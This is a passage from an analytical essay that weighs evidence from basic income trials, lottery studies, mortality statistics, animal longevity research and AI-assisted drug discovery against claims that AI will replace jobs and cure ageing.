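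Another suggested explanation is that the Germans benefited from staying in work, since a job provides company, status and a routine. The two groups cut their hours by about the same amount, which weakens this explanation, but nearly all the Germans had a job to begin with, compared with only 58 per cent of the Americans. The happiest recipients in these trials had both a basic income and a job, which is quite different from the life the utopians describe.

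Savings could explain part of the lasting gain. German recipients saved about €455 a month more than they would have without the payments, or about €16,000 over three years. Those who kept that money were still better off 18 months after the payments stopped. Bohmann and colleagues put more weight on habits such as better sleep and more time with friends, which may have continued on their own. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. A survey several years later, after people had spent the savings, would test them better.

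Disappointment in the control group is another possible explanation. More than two million people applied for the German payments after a public call that named the amount, whereas Americans had only received a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. Bohmann and colleagues reply that the gain in mental health came almost entirely from recipients getting better, while the control group stayed about the same. That is a good answer for mental health but not for sense of purpose, which rose by 0.12 SD among recipients and fell by 0.13 SD in the control group. Slightly more than half of the difference in purpose therefore came from the control group's decline. The effect on purpose was also only weakly significant when the researchers compared the two groups without adjusting for their starting levels.

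Marinescu uses the American health results to argue that lost income will be easier to replace than the happiness and meaning people get from jobs. The German trial gives some reason to think that cash can improve well-being. It provides much less evidence about meaning, and none about people who have lost their jobs.

### Finland and Kenya

In 2017 and 2018 Finland's government ran a different kind of experiment, paying €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people who were chosen at random and obliged to take part. The payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, so recipients were hardly any richer while out of work. The main change was that they no longer had to look for a job to get the money, and they kept it if they found one.

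Economists predicted two opposite effects. People no longer required to look for work might stop looking, but because they could now keep the payment on top of a wage, they might also take jobs they would have turned down before. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Verho and others that found no effect on employment, so either both effects were small or they cancelled out. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for other unemployed people, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

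Finnish recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 in the control group. This is encouraging because it suggests that people may value receiving money without conditions, even when they get little extra. But the evidence is shaky, because only about a third of recipients and a fifth of the control group answered the survey, and nobody had asked them the same question before the trial began.

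The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in Kenya. In 44 villages, every adult receives about $22.50 a month for twelve years. Adults in 80 other villages received the same monthly amount for two years, those in 71 villages received about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. After about two years, people in the twelve-year and two-year villages had received the same amount of money and differed only in what they expected to get later, so researchers can compare them to test the effect of promising further payments.

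People who expected twelve years of payments started more businesses than people who expected two. Many pooled their monthly payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the whole pot, to get a sum large enough to invest. People in the villages that received payments did not work less overall, but they moved from working for wages to working for themselves.

Kenya's results are probably a poor guide to how people would behave in a rich, automated economy. In a poor village, $500 can buy a cow or stock a shop, so cash can create work. An American who gets $1,000 a month usually has no similar investment to make. Extra money also tends to make more difference to the well-being of people who have little. *Cash transfers*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies in poorer countries, found an average gain in well-being of 0.10 SD after two years, fading by about 0.02 SD a year. The gains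 were larger where the payment was large compared with people's previous income. The German gain was over three times the average, even though Germany is far richer than any country in the analysis. That is a reason to run a larger German trial before relying on the result.

### Would a permanent payment have a larger effect?

Few people would give up a career for a payment that will stop in three years. OpenResearch repeatedly reminded its participants of the end date, and in the final year recipients did more to look for work. If the money had been permanent, more of them might have quit. A permanent income could also do more for well-being, since people could move house, have children or retrain without worrying about when it would end.

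However, people might respond to a permanent $1,000 a month in much the same way as they did to a temporary one, because they seem to have treated each month's cash as money for that month. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients used nearly all of the money as it arrived, either to buy goods or to work less. If people planned as economic models usually assume, a 30-year-old would spread three years of payments over the rest of her life and spend only about a tenth of the money while it was arriving.

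Lottery winners provide a second source of evidence, because they keep their money and how much they win depends on luck. Swedish researchers linked lottery records to tax data for large numbers of players and found that winners earned roughly $1,100 a year less for each $100,000 won, a reduction that lasted for many years. Most winners kept working, which suggests that even large, permanent wealth does not make most people leave their jobs. American winners seem to cut back more. Vivalt and colleagues found a response between the estimates from different lottery studies.

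Bohmann and colleagues cite a study by Lindqvist and others, who surveyed Swedish lottery winners five to 22 years after the draw. Life satisfaction was 0.034 SD higher for every $100,000 won, and mental health was no better. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, someone would have to win about $1 million to match the gain in life satisfaction that Germans reported from €43,200.

Bohmann and colleagues argue that regular payments work better than a windfall because they are predictable and nobody has to manage a large sum. That may be part of the reason for the roughly twentyfold difference per dollar, but the timing of payments seems unlikely to explain all of it. Chance or disappointment in a small trial could account for some. The American payments were also monthly, and their benefits disappeared. The Swedish result does show that a small gain in life satisfaction can last for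 many years.

Lottery players may differ from other people, and a prize is wealth rather than a guaranteed income. A larger problem for the utopian case is that winners' jobs still existed, so they could choose how much to work. Those who retired early could also enjoy being richer than their neighbours, an advantage that not everyone can have.

### Prices, taxes and neighbours

If a charity gives cash to 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, employers have no reason to change wages and landlords none to raise rents. A payment to everyone could change wages and raise rents. Researchers can detect such effects only by giving cash to whole communities.

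In an earlier programme in western Kenya, GiveDirectly gave one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households. In the areas with the most recipients, the grants equalled around 15 per cent of a year's local output. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average. Each dollar given raised local output by roughly $2.50, because recipients spent the money at shops and mills that could serve more customers at little extra cost. This partly supports Musk's claim that large cheques need not cause inflation, but it doesn't show how they would affect rents in London or San Francisco.

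Alaska's dividend, which goes to the whole state and has no end date, is the closest thing to a universal basic income in a rich country. Jones and Marinescu, cited by Bernhard and colleagues, found that it had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. People may have worked a little less while the money they spent created jobs for others. But the dividend was $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on.

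Oil paid for the cash in Alaska, foreign donors paid for it in Kenya, and donors also funded the American and German trials. None of these programmes raised taxes to pay for the cash, though the simulations discussed earlier suggest that the choice of tax can decide whether a basic income makes people better or worse off. The trials also left out most of the people who would have to pay the tax. Within the OpenResearch sample, people with higher incomes cut their earnings by more, so a payment to everyone might reduce work by more than a payment to the poor does, even before counting the effect of any tax.

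No trial has given people cash in place of a job that no longer existed. Recipients who worked less chose to, and they could usually go back. That is very different from being unable to find work, which seriously harms many people even when they have money. But unemployment today sets people apart from friends and relatives who have jobs, which it might not do in a society where hardly anyone worked.

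The trials give a little evidence about how a basic income might change attitudes to work. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients came to value work more than the control group did, and to think worse of people who do not work. But most people around them still had jobs, and some recipients may have wanted to show that they were not idle. A generation that had never seen its parents go to work could feel differently, and a three-year trial with a thousand recipients cannot test that.

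## The argument that AI could cure ageing

Three years of extra cash did not make the American recipients physically healthier, so the longer lives in the utopian case would have to come mainly from medicine. The fourth premise is that AI will bring ageing under medical control, which Amodei thinks could happen within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving.

### What a cure could mean

People use the phrase "curing ageing" for four different achievements:

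- Curing the diseases of old age. Doctors could cure cancer, heart disease and dementia, but the body would still wear out at the same speed.
- Slowing ageing. The body would deteriorate more gradually, so a person of 70 might be as healthy as a person of 55 is now.
- Reversing ageing. Treatments would return old tissue to a younger state.
- Reaching longevity escape velocity. Medicine would add at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so people would not run out of expected years even if no single treatment stopped ageing.

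In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004) argued that even a modest treatment could matter a great deal. If it gives people twenty more healthy years, researchers have twenty years to invent a better treatment, which the same people can then receive. He was answering biologists such as David Sinclair, who had reassured critics of life extension that medicine could lengthen human life by only about 30 per cent. De Grey thought the critics were right to expect one success to lead to much larger ones.

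Lifespan is how long a person lives. The longest on record is 122 years, reached by Jeanne Calment of France. Healthspan is the number of years a person spends in good health. A treatment that keeps very sick people alive can lengthen their lifespan without lengthening their healthspan.

Life expectancy usually means period life expectancy, which is how long newborns would live on average if the death rate at every age stayed at this year's level. Cohort life expectancy is how long people born in a particular year actually live on average, so for recent birth years it has to be a forecast.

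### How the risk of death rises with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying grows by a constant percentage with each year of age. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives the modern version of his law, in which the risk doubles about every eight years. As a formula:

yearly risk of death at age t = α × e^(βt)

Here α sets the general level of risk and β sets how fast it rises with age. The risk doubles every 0.693/β years. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the formula to American men in 2010–2019 and finds an α of 0.000058 and a β of 0.085, so the risk doubles every 8.2 years. With those values, the yearly risk of death is about 0.17 per cent at 40, 1 per cent at 60 and 5 per cent at 80.

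If medicine halved the risk of death at every age, a man of 88 would face the risk that a man of 80 faces now, so everyone would gain about eight years. Each further halving would add about another eight. Extending life from 80 to 150 years would take 70/8, or 8.75, halvings, which would cut the risk to about 1/430 of its present level. Doctors would have to prevent more than 99.7 per cent of the deaths that now occur at each age.

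This is why curing cancer would add only a few years of life. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Germany, and by the formula, removing a quarter of the risk at every age adds 3.3 years. *The price of curing cancer* (Gandjour, 2021) used real German death rates and found a similar gain of 3.25 years in life expectancy at birth. It cites estimates of about four years for the Netherlands and two to three for the United States. A man cured of cancer at 75 still has a 75-year-old heart and brain. Even preventing nine out of ten deaths from all causes would add only about 27 years.

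Slowing ageing has a much larger effect. If β were half as large from birth, half of men would live past 147, compared with 81 now. But the benefit depends heavily on when the slowing starts:

| Age at which risk starts climbing half as fast | Median age at death now | Median age at death with slower ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 81 | 147 |
| 30 | 82 | 117 |
| 50 | 82 | 100 |
| 60 | 83 | 93 |

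A treatment that nearly doubled the lifespan of newborns would give today's 60-year-olds about ten more years. To gain more, older people would need a treatment that reverses ageing. The median 70-year-old man has about 15 years left, and returning his whole body to the condition of a 50-year-old would raise that to 32.

If ageing stopped at 40 and the risk of death stayed at 0.17 per cent a year, half of 40-year-olds would live another 400 years. They could still die in accidents. A writer quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?* calls people "medically immortal" if they can still die, but not from disease or age.

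These numbers are rough because the formula fits American men well only from about age 40. Researchers also disagree about very old people. Some have found that the risk of death climbs more slowly after 80 or even levels off, while others attribute those findings to errors in recorded ages. If the risk does level off, somewhat smaller cuts in it would get people to 150.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei bases his forecast on how biology makes progress. His reasoning has five steps:

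1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology.
2. With much more talent, researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.
3. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.
4. Five to ten years would therefore bring the progress that people alone would have made in 50 to 100.
5. Doubling the human lifespan to 150 is "on trend" for a century of progress.

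The discoveries he has in mind are mostly tools for measuring or changing living things. They include gene sequencing, better microscopes, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells and alter them to attack cancer.

His figure of "more than half" is a guess, and the result depends heavily on what happens to the rest. If major discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, making major discoveries ten times as fast speeds up biology by a factor of 5.5. A decade would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range. If the two halves depend on each other as strongly as the tasks in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, the pace of progress would less than double. Amodei can answer that AI would speed up the other half too, because he expects it to do nearly everything biologists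 do, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

### Would more talent be enough?

Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that biology is short of talent. The same few people often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of these discoveries began as small, neglected projects. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a natural defence that bacteria use against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

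The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers worked out what CRISPR did for bacteria by matching its sequences to the DNA of viruses, but in the 1980s they had very little viral DNA to compare them with, so even a genius might have been stuck. Skill is also probably only part of the reason some people make several discoveries, since early success brings money, equipment and good students.

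In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies to Amodei that slow experiments and poor data hold biology back more than a shortage of intelligence does. Inserting a new piece of DNA into cells, a routine step, can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists have studied *E. coli* more than any other bacterium, but they still do not know what hundreds of its genes do and cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in it.

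McCarty also describes how unpredictable cells can be. When researchers deleted the gene for an important protein called Akt1 in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died as newborns, but the rest seemed entirely normal, presumably because other proteins took over. He quotes a laboratory head whose team spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

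Amodei could partly answer McCarty with McCarty's own solutions, which are to make DNA cheaper to manufacture, replace *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes instead of every 20, and eventually simulate whole cells on computers. Many very capable AIs working as researchers could help with all three. But simulating a cell first requires much better measurements of real ones, so the greatest speed-up may come late in Amodei's decade.

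### Experiments on ageing take a long time

Amodei accepts that running many experiments in parallel does not make any of them shorter, which is why he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year. This is a particular problem for research on ageing. Laboratory mice live for two to three years, so a decade allows only three or four successive experiments that follow mice from youth to death. In people, a treatment begun at 50 might take thirty years to show its full effect. Amodei admits in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within his timeframe of five to ten years without anyone knowing by then.

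Researchers could work faster if they had a quick measure of how fast someone is ageing. Amodei guesses that this is the most important missing tool, and says a drug must not be able to improve the measure without slowing ageing. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) proposes 12 candidates, all bodily changes that seem to appear in mice whenever a diet, a drug or a mutation slows ageing. Researchers still have to test whether the same changes indicate slower ageing in dogs, monkeys and people.

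Researchers would have to check at least once that a measure of ageing predicts longer human lives, which seems to require waiting for people to die. In a trial of old people, that wait could be as short as a year. Among 10,000 men aged 80, about 520 would die within a year. If a drug cut their risk by a quarter, about 390 would die, and a trial with 10,000 such men in each group could detect the difference. The trial could not show whether taking the same drug from age 40 would let people live to 150.

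### Is a lifespan of 150 on trend?

Amodei points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, and says that another doubling would bring it to 150. But that was a rise of 35 years, and another 35 would bring life expectancy only to 110. Demographers who expect the trend to continue usually mean that life expectancy will rise by a constant number of years per decade, not that it will keep doubling.

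Much of the past gain in life expectancy also came from saving children. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) breaks down the increase by age. In Switzerland, cohort life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years for each successive year of birth between 1900 and 1938. Lower death rates among children under five contributed 0.24 years of this, and lower death rates above the age of 60 contributed 0.11 years. Nearly all children in rich countries now survive, so preventing more child deaths can add little to life expectancy there.

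Andrade and colleagues forecast that for people born between 1939 and 2000, life expectancy in the leading countries will rise 37 to 52 per cent more slowly than before. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average. In the main forecast, no birth year up to 2000 reaches that average. Even when the researchers assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, Swiss life expectancy rose by only 0.32 years with each successive birth year.

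Amodei recognises that slowing ageing is different from preventing early deaths. He argues that a smooth trend in anything complicated always comes from adding up very different advances, so people would probably have found a way to keep life expectancy rising. His argument has some support, since treatments for heart disease replaced vaccines and clean water as the main source of gains. But the rise in life expectancy has been slowing for decades.

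Another way to estimate the effect of a compressed century is to use the Gompertz formula. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. If death rates from every cause fell that fast for a hundred years, the risk of dying at each age would drop to 13 per cent of its present level. That would add about 24 years to life expectancy, raising it from 80 to about 104.

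That would still be a huge achievement, and it would briefly exceed escape velocity. Each birthday raises a man's risk of death by about 9 per cent, so to keep his remaining life expectancy from shrinking, medicine has to cut the risk at every age by about 8 per cent a year. Fitting a century of 2 per cent annual declines into a decade would cut it by 18 per cent a year. But once the decade ended and progress slowed, remaining life expectancy would start shrinking again. For people to reach 150, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing itself, which a century of ordinary medical progress would not do.

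### The case that radical life extension is implausible

The American demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued for decades that life expectancy is approaching a limit. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he wrote in 1990 that life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested this with death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest. Gains in life expectancy had slowed in all of them except South Korea and Hong Kong.

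Olshansky's team defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade, which rich countries achieved for much of the twentieth century. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 would reach 100 at present death rates. Olshansky compares medicine to a game of Whac-A-Mole in which the moles are diseases, and more of them come up, faster, as people age. The Gompertz formula describes the same problem, with an adult's risk of death rising exponentially with age.

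*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 per cent cut in death rates, close to the 8 per cent that the formula gives. For women, going from 88 to 89 would take a surprisingly large cut of 20.3 per cent. The paper also reports that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing most of today's major causes of death, which agrees with the formula's estimate that going from 85 to 110 means preventing about 89 per cent of deaths.

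De Grey accepts the data but objects to the paper's title, which calls radical life extension implausible in this century. He says the paper gives no basis for assuming that breakthroughs against ageing will not happen. William Mair, a Harvard biologist, says in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* that past data show how long people can live with existing medicine, but not whether new medicine could break that limit. Blagosklonny (2021) adds in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that the record of 122 years was set when nobody had used treatments for ageing.

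Olshansky largely agrees with them. His team's conclusion applies only if nobody finds a way to slow biological ageing, and the paper says that its limits "are not brick walls". In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet him that someone already alive would live to 150. Both men think this would take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century, but they disagree about whether one will come. Past death rates can't show which of them is right. The best evidence comes from animals, in which researchers have already slowed ageing.

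### What has worked in animals

*Sex-specific insights into drug-induced lifespan extension and weight loss in mice* covers 373 experiments that tested the effect of 134 compounds on mouse lifespan. Treatment significantly lengthened average or median lifespan in 36 per cent of the experiments on males and 29 per cent of those on females. Many of these results are unreliable. Nobody has independently confirmed most of the best ones, and some date from the 1950s.

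The American government's Interventions Testing Program is much stricter. It tests each drug at three laboratories, on genetically varied mice of both sexes, and publishes failures as well as successes. Austad and colleagues report that 14 drugs or combinations have passed. Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent rejection of transplanted kidneys, raised median lifespan by 23 per cent in males and 26 per cent in females. Rapamycin with acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised it by 29 per cent in males, the largest gain so far.

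Most of these drugs work even when mice first get them in late middle age, which is encouraging for people who are no longer young. But nine of the 14 treatments lengthened the lives of males only, and nobody is sure why. One of them, canagliflozin, shortened the lives of females that started it late.

About 80 per cent of these mice die of cancer, so a drug could lengthen their lives just by preventing tumours. Rapamycin seems to do more than that. Researchers looked for ten kinds of age-related damage in mice at 22 months, and treated mice had less of nine of them. The difference was statistically significant for five, including damage to the heart and tendons. This is fairly good evidence that rapamycin slows ageing in mice.

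The limited effect of drugs on rodent lifespans is a problem for Amodei's forecast. He mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, but the best result in the stricter mouse programme is 29 per cent. The same gain in people would extend a lifespan of 80 years to 103, while reaching 150 would require a gain of 88 per cent. Mutations do better than drugs, and one that stunts the growth of mice lengthens their lives by more than 40 per cent.

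A treatment may not lengthen people's lives by the same percentage as it lengthens those of mice. In *Analysis of lifespan across diversity outbred mouse studies identifies multiple longevity-associated loci*, one group of female mice that ate 30 per cent less had 0.47 times the usual risk of death and lived 26 per cent longer. According to the Gompertz formula, cutting a person's risk by the same factor would add only about nine years, or 11 per cent. Rapamycin from middle age cut the mice's risk by about a quarter, which in people would lengthen life about as much as curing cancer. Nobody knows whether the percentage gain in lifespan or the cut in risk better predicts what would happen in people.

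### Whether the results carry over to people

Effects often shrink or disappear when researchers move from simple animals to complex ones. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms, but no single mutation is known to do anything similar in mammals. Burdusel, Coman and colleagues (2024), in *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species*, collected results for several well-known drugs. Those for metformin, a common diabetes drug, show how inconsistent the evidence can be:

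| Species | What happened with metformin |
|---|---|
| Yeast | Lived about 50% longer in one study |
| Worms | Lived up to 36% longer in one study; died sooner in another if they started the drug in old age |
| Flies | No gain at low doses, shorter lives at high doses |
| Mice | 4–6% longer in one study and 38% in another; 14% shorter at a high dose |
| People with diabetes | Survived better than people without diabetes for three years, but worse after five |

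The human result is weak evidence in either direction, because diabetes itself shortens lives.

Eating much less has lengthened life in more kinds of animals than any drug has, but the results in monkeys conflict. Austad and colleagues describe two long studies of rhesus macaques. The monkeys that ate less lived longer in the study with the heavier comparison group, but not in the other. Perhaps the diet mainly protected monkeys from the effects of overeating. In a two-year human trial, volunteers could not cut their food as much as researchers cut laboratory animals' food, but eating a little less still benefited their hearts and metabolism.

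Some people in Ecuador have a mutation that makes their bodies insensitive to growth hormone, much like one that lengthens the lives of mice. They provide a rough test of whether such mutations also lengthen human lives. They rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they do not clearly live longer than their relatives, partly because many die in accidents or from alcohol.

Another argument for optimism is that some species live much longer than people. Amodei notes that some turtles live for 200 years, so people are not at a theoretical limit. Bowhead whales are a better example because they are mammals and can also live for about 200 years. They show that a warm-blooded body can last that long, but not that a drug could make a human body last as long. Whales evolved their long lives over millions of years, through changes that affect them from conception. Powerful AI might work out which of those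 changes matter, but a treatment would have to produce similar effects in adults whose bodies had developed without them.

### Making old cells young again

Reprogramming is the most ambitious of the current approaches because it aims to reverse ageing. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for turning adult cells back into something like embryonic ones by switching on four genes. These cells can become any type of cell, but they have lost their old function, which would be disastrous in a heart or brain. In partial reprogramming, researchers try to stop early enough that a cell becomes younger but keeps doing its job. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that the method has lengthened the remaining lives of old animals. Even doubling an animal's remaining life can add little to its whole lifespan, for example if it had one month to live and gets two.

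Researchers have begun to try partial reprogramming in people. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), in April 2026 an ophthalmologist in California injected a treatment that David Sinclair had helped invent into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. By October three people had received the treatment. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that it appeared safe and that two of them showed early signs of better vision.

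Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, and better eyesight would not by itself mean that their eye cells had become younger. If larger trials confirm the improvement, they would provide the first good evidence that partial reprogramming can restore function in people as well as in animals.

Treating a whole body would be much harder than treating an eye. Cells that revert too far can form tumours, and a body has trillions of cells of many types, each of which may need a different dose. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that doctors could get the balance right in all of them without serious side effects. AI might help to find the right dose for each type of cell, but researchers would still have to monitor treated animals, and later people, for years to check for cancer.

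## How far AI medicine has come and what slows it

Nobody has shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. The closest so far are an AI-designed drug for a lung disease of old age, which has entered its final stage of testing, and a reprogramming treatment that three people have received in one eye. Both have years of trials ahead.

### From an idea to an approved drug

Most new drugs begin with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to help cause a disease. Researchers look for a drug that changes what the target does, then test it in cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, they test it in people. Phase 1 trials check safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the American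 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve it.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | 3–5 years | Most ideas fail | Most of it |
| Animal safety tests | 1–2 years | Varies widely | Some tests, if computers can predict harm |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Choosing doses |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Choosing and recruiting patients |
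| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Recruitment and analysis, but not follow-up |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing and checking documents |

The time for discovery comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. The figures for human trials and approval come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, which tracked drugs between 2011 and 2020. About 8 per cent of drugs that enter human trials reach patients, a figure found by multiplying the last four shares. The four steps take 10.5 years in total. Amodei gives a lower figure of seven to eight years for a drug to get through the regulatory pipeline in America or Europe.

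### What faster discovery would save

Suppose discovering a drug takes four years, and trials and approval take seven. If AI cut discovery time to zero, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of eleven, about 1.6 times as fast. To make the whole process ten times as fast, trials and approval would also have to shrink to about 13 months.

AI could also help by producing drugs that fail less often. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs discovered with AI had passed phase 1 in 80 to 90 per cent of cases and phase 2 in about 40 per cent, although only ten had finished phase 2. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18 per cent of such drugs would reach patients. Developers would then have to test about six drugs for each success, rather than thirteen.

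Companies could also test many candidates at once. If each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n candidates succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Candidates tested at once | 8% chance each | 18% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 10 | 57% | 86% |
| 50 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that one drug's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If all fifty drugs attack the same target and that target doesn't cause the disease, they will all fail. Companies spent about two decades on Alzheimer's drugs aimed at a single protein, amyloid, and nearly all of those drugs failed.

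Medicine could come closest to Amodei's forecast of a century's progress in a decade by running more trials in parallel. Ten times as many trials could eventually produce ten times as many drugs a year, but the first of those drugs would still take seven years to arrive. Researchers who needed results from patients before they could design a better treatment would complete only one full round in a decade. This matters a great deal for ageing, because de Grey's route to escape velocity depends on each treatment keeping people alive long enough to receive a better one.

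### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease mostly of older people in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Rentosertib was the first drug with both a target found by AI and a structure generated by AI to reach phase 3, according to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026). The company's software ranked possible targets, partly by their relevance to ageing, and chose an enzyme called TNIK. Another system then generated molecules that could block it.

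*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, this figure and the reported cost of about $150,000 should be treated with caution because both come from the industry.

In a phase 2a trial, a small early test of benefit, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air after a full breath than at the start, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 ml less. Doctors usually consider a change of about 80 ml large enough to matter to a patient.

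A gain is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline. But *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo. A single patient who gained half a litre would have raised the average for those 18 by 28 ml. The trial's main purpose was to count side effects. Drug Discovery and Development quotes the researchers as saying liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

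The phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken a dose. The company first gave the drug to a volunteer in late 2021, so human testing had already lasted nearly five years, more than three times the reported 18 months of discovery. Even if the company recruits everyone quickly, the trial cannot finish before the autumn of 2027.

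Recent trials of other drugs for lung scarring show how easily a promising treatment can disappoint. HCPLive's *Pamufetinib Fails to Slow FVC Decline in Progressive Fibrosing ILD* (2026) describes a phase 2b trial with 243 patients. Those on the higher dose of pamufetinib lost 158 ml of forced vital capacity (FVC) in 26 weeks, compared with 64 ml for patients who stayed on existing drugs. Admilparant did better in a phase 3 trial with about 1,255 patients, but Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports that only the lower dose clearly worked. The higher dose's effect was not statistically significant.

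Trials of this size also limit how many drugs companies can test at once. About 100,000 Americans have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. If AI produced a hundred drugs for it that were good enough for phase 3, trials as large as admilparant's would need 125,500 patients in total.

### Proteins designed by AI

AI has also helped researchers redesign the proteins that reprogram cells, though so far only in laboratory dishes. In August 2025 OpenAI announced results from its work with Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up in which Altman had invested $180 million. A small language model trained on biological data proposed new versions of two of Yamanaka's four proteins. The best versions raised stem-cell markers to more than 50 times the level the natural proteins produced. More than 30 per cent of the model's versions of one protein, SOX2, outperformed the natural one in an initial screen. The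 treated cells also showed less DNA damage.

These markers show that a cell is returning to an embryonic-like state, which is useful for growing replacement tissue. Partial reprogramming has to stop well before cells reach that state. A protein that pushes cells back more strongly could make the treatment more effective, but it could also make tumours more likely.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers usually use specialised biology models for this, and such models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

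At that rate, a laboratory has to make about nine designs to find one that binds. McCarty puts the price of manufactured DNA at about 10 cents per letter, and a protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters. The DNA for nine such proteins would cost about $2,700, compared with $30,000 if only one design in a hundred worked. Better predictions can therefore partly offset the high cost of experiments. But a protein that binds its target in a dish is still far from being a drug, because it also has to reach the right tissue, do something useful there and avoid provoking the immune system.

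### Reprogramming in the eye

The glaucoma treatment, ER-100, is the first partial reprogramming treatment to be tested in people. It is based on mouse experiments that Sinclair's laboratory published in 2020, and Life Biosciences, a company he co-founded, is developing it. A modified virus carries three of Yamanaka's four genes into the eye, leaving out the one most closely linked to cell growth. The genes switch on when the patient takes a common antibiotic, doxycycline, and switch off when the patient stops.

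DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) reports that by day 56 none of the three patients had a serious side effect. Two had improved by more than 4 decibels at at least 28 per cent of the points in a test of their field of vision. An improvement of 4 decibels means a patient can detect a light about 2.5 times fainter than before.

The trial had no control group, and everyone knew they were getting the treatment. The test requires patients to concentrate and respond to faint flashes, so practice can improve the score. The company did not publish full maps of the patients' vision or say whether they could read more letters on an eye chart. Patients take the antibiotic for eight weeks, so results from day 56 cannot show whether the improvement lasts once the genes are off.

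The next group will receive three times the dose. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and six with another disease of the optic nerve, finish the main part of the trial in 2027, and follow patients until 2032.

Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher quoted in Scientific American's *World-first*, thinks the eye is a good place to start because side effects there are less likely to kill someone, but he still considers the potential for catastrophic side effects high. The company hopes to rejuvenate whole bodies someday but is not trying to now, its chief scientist told the magazine.

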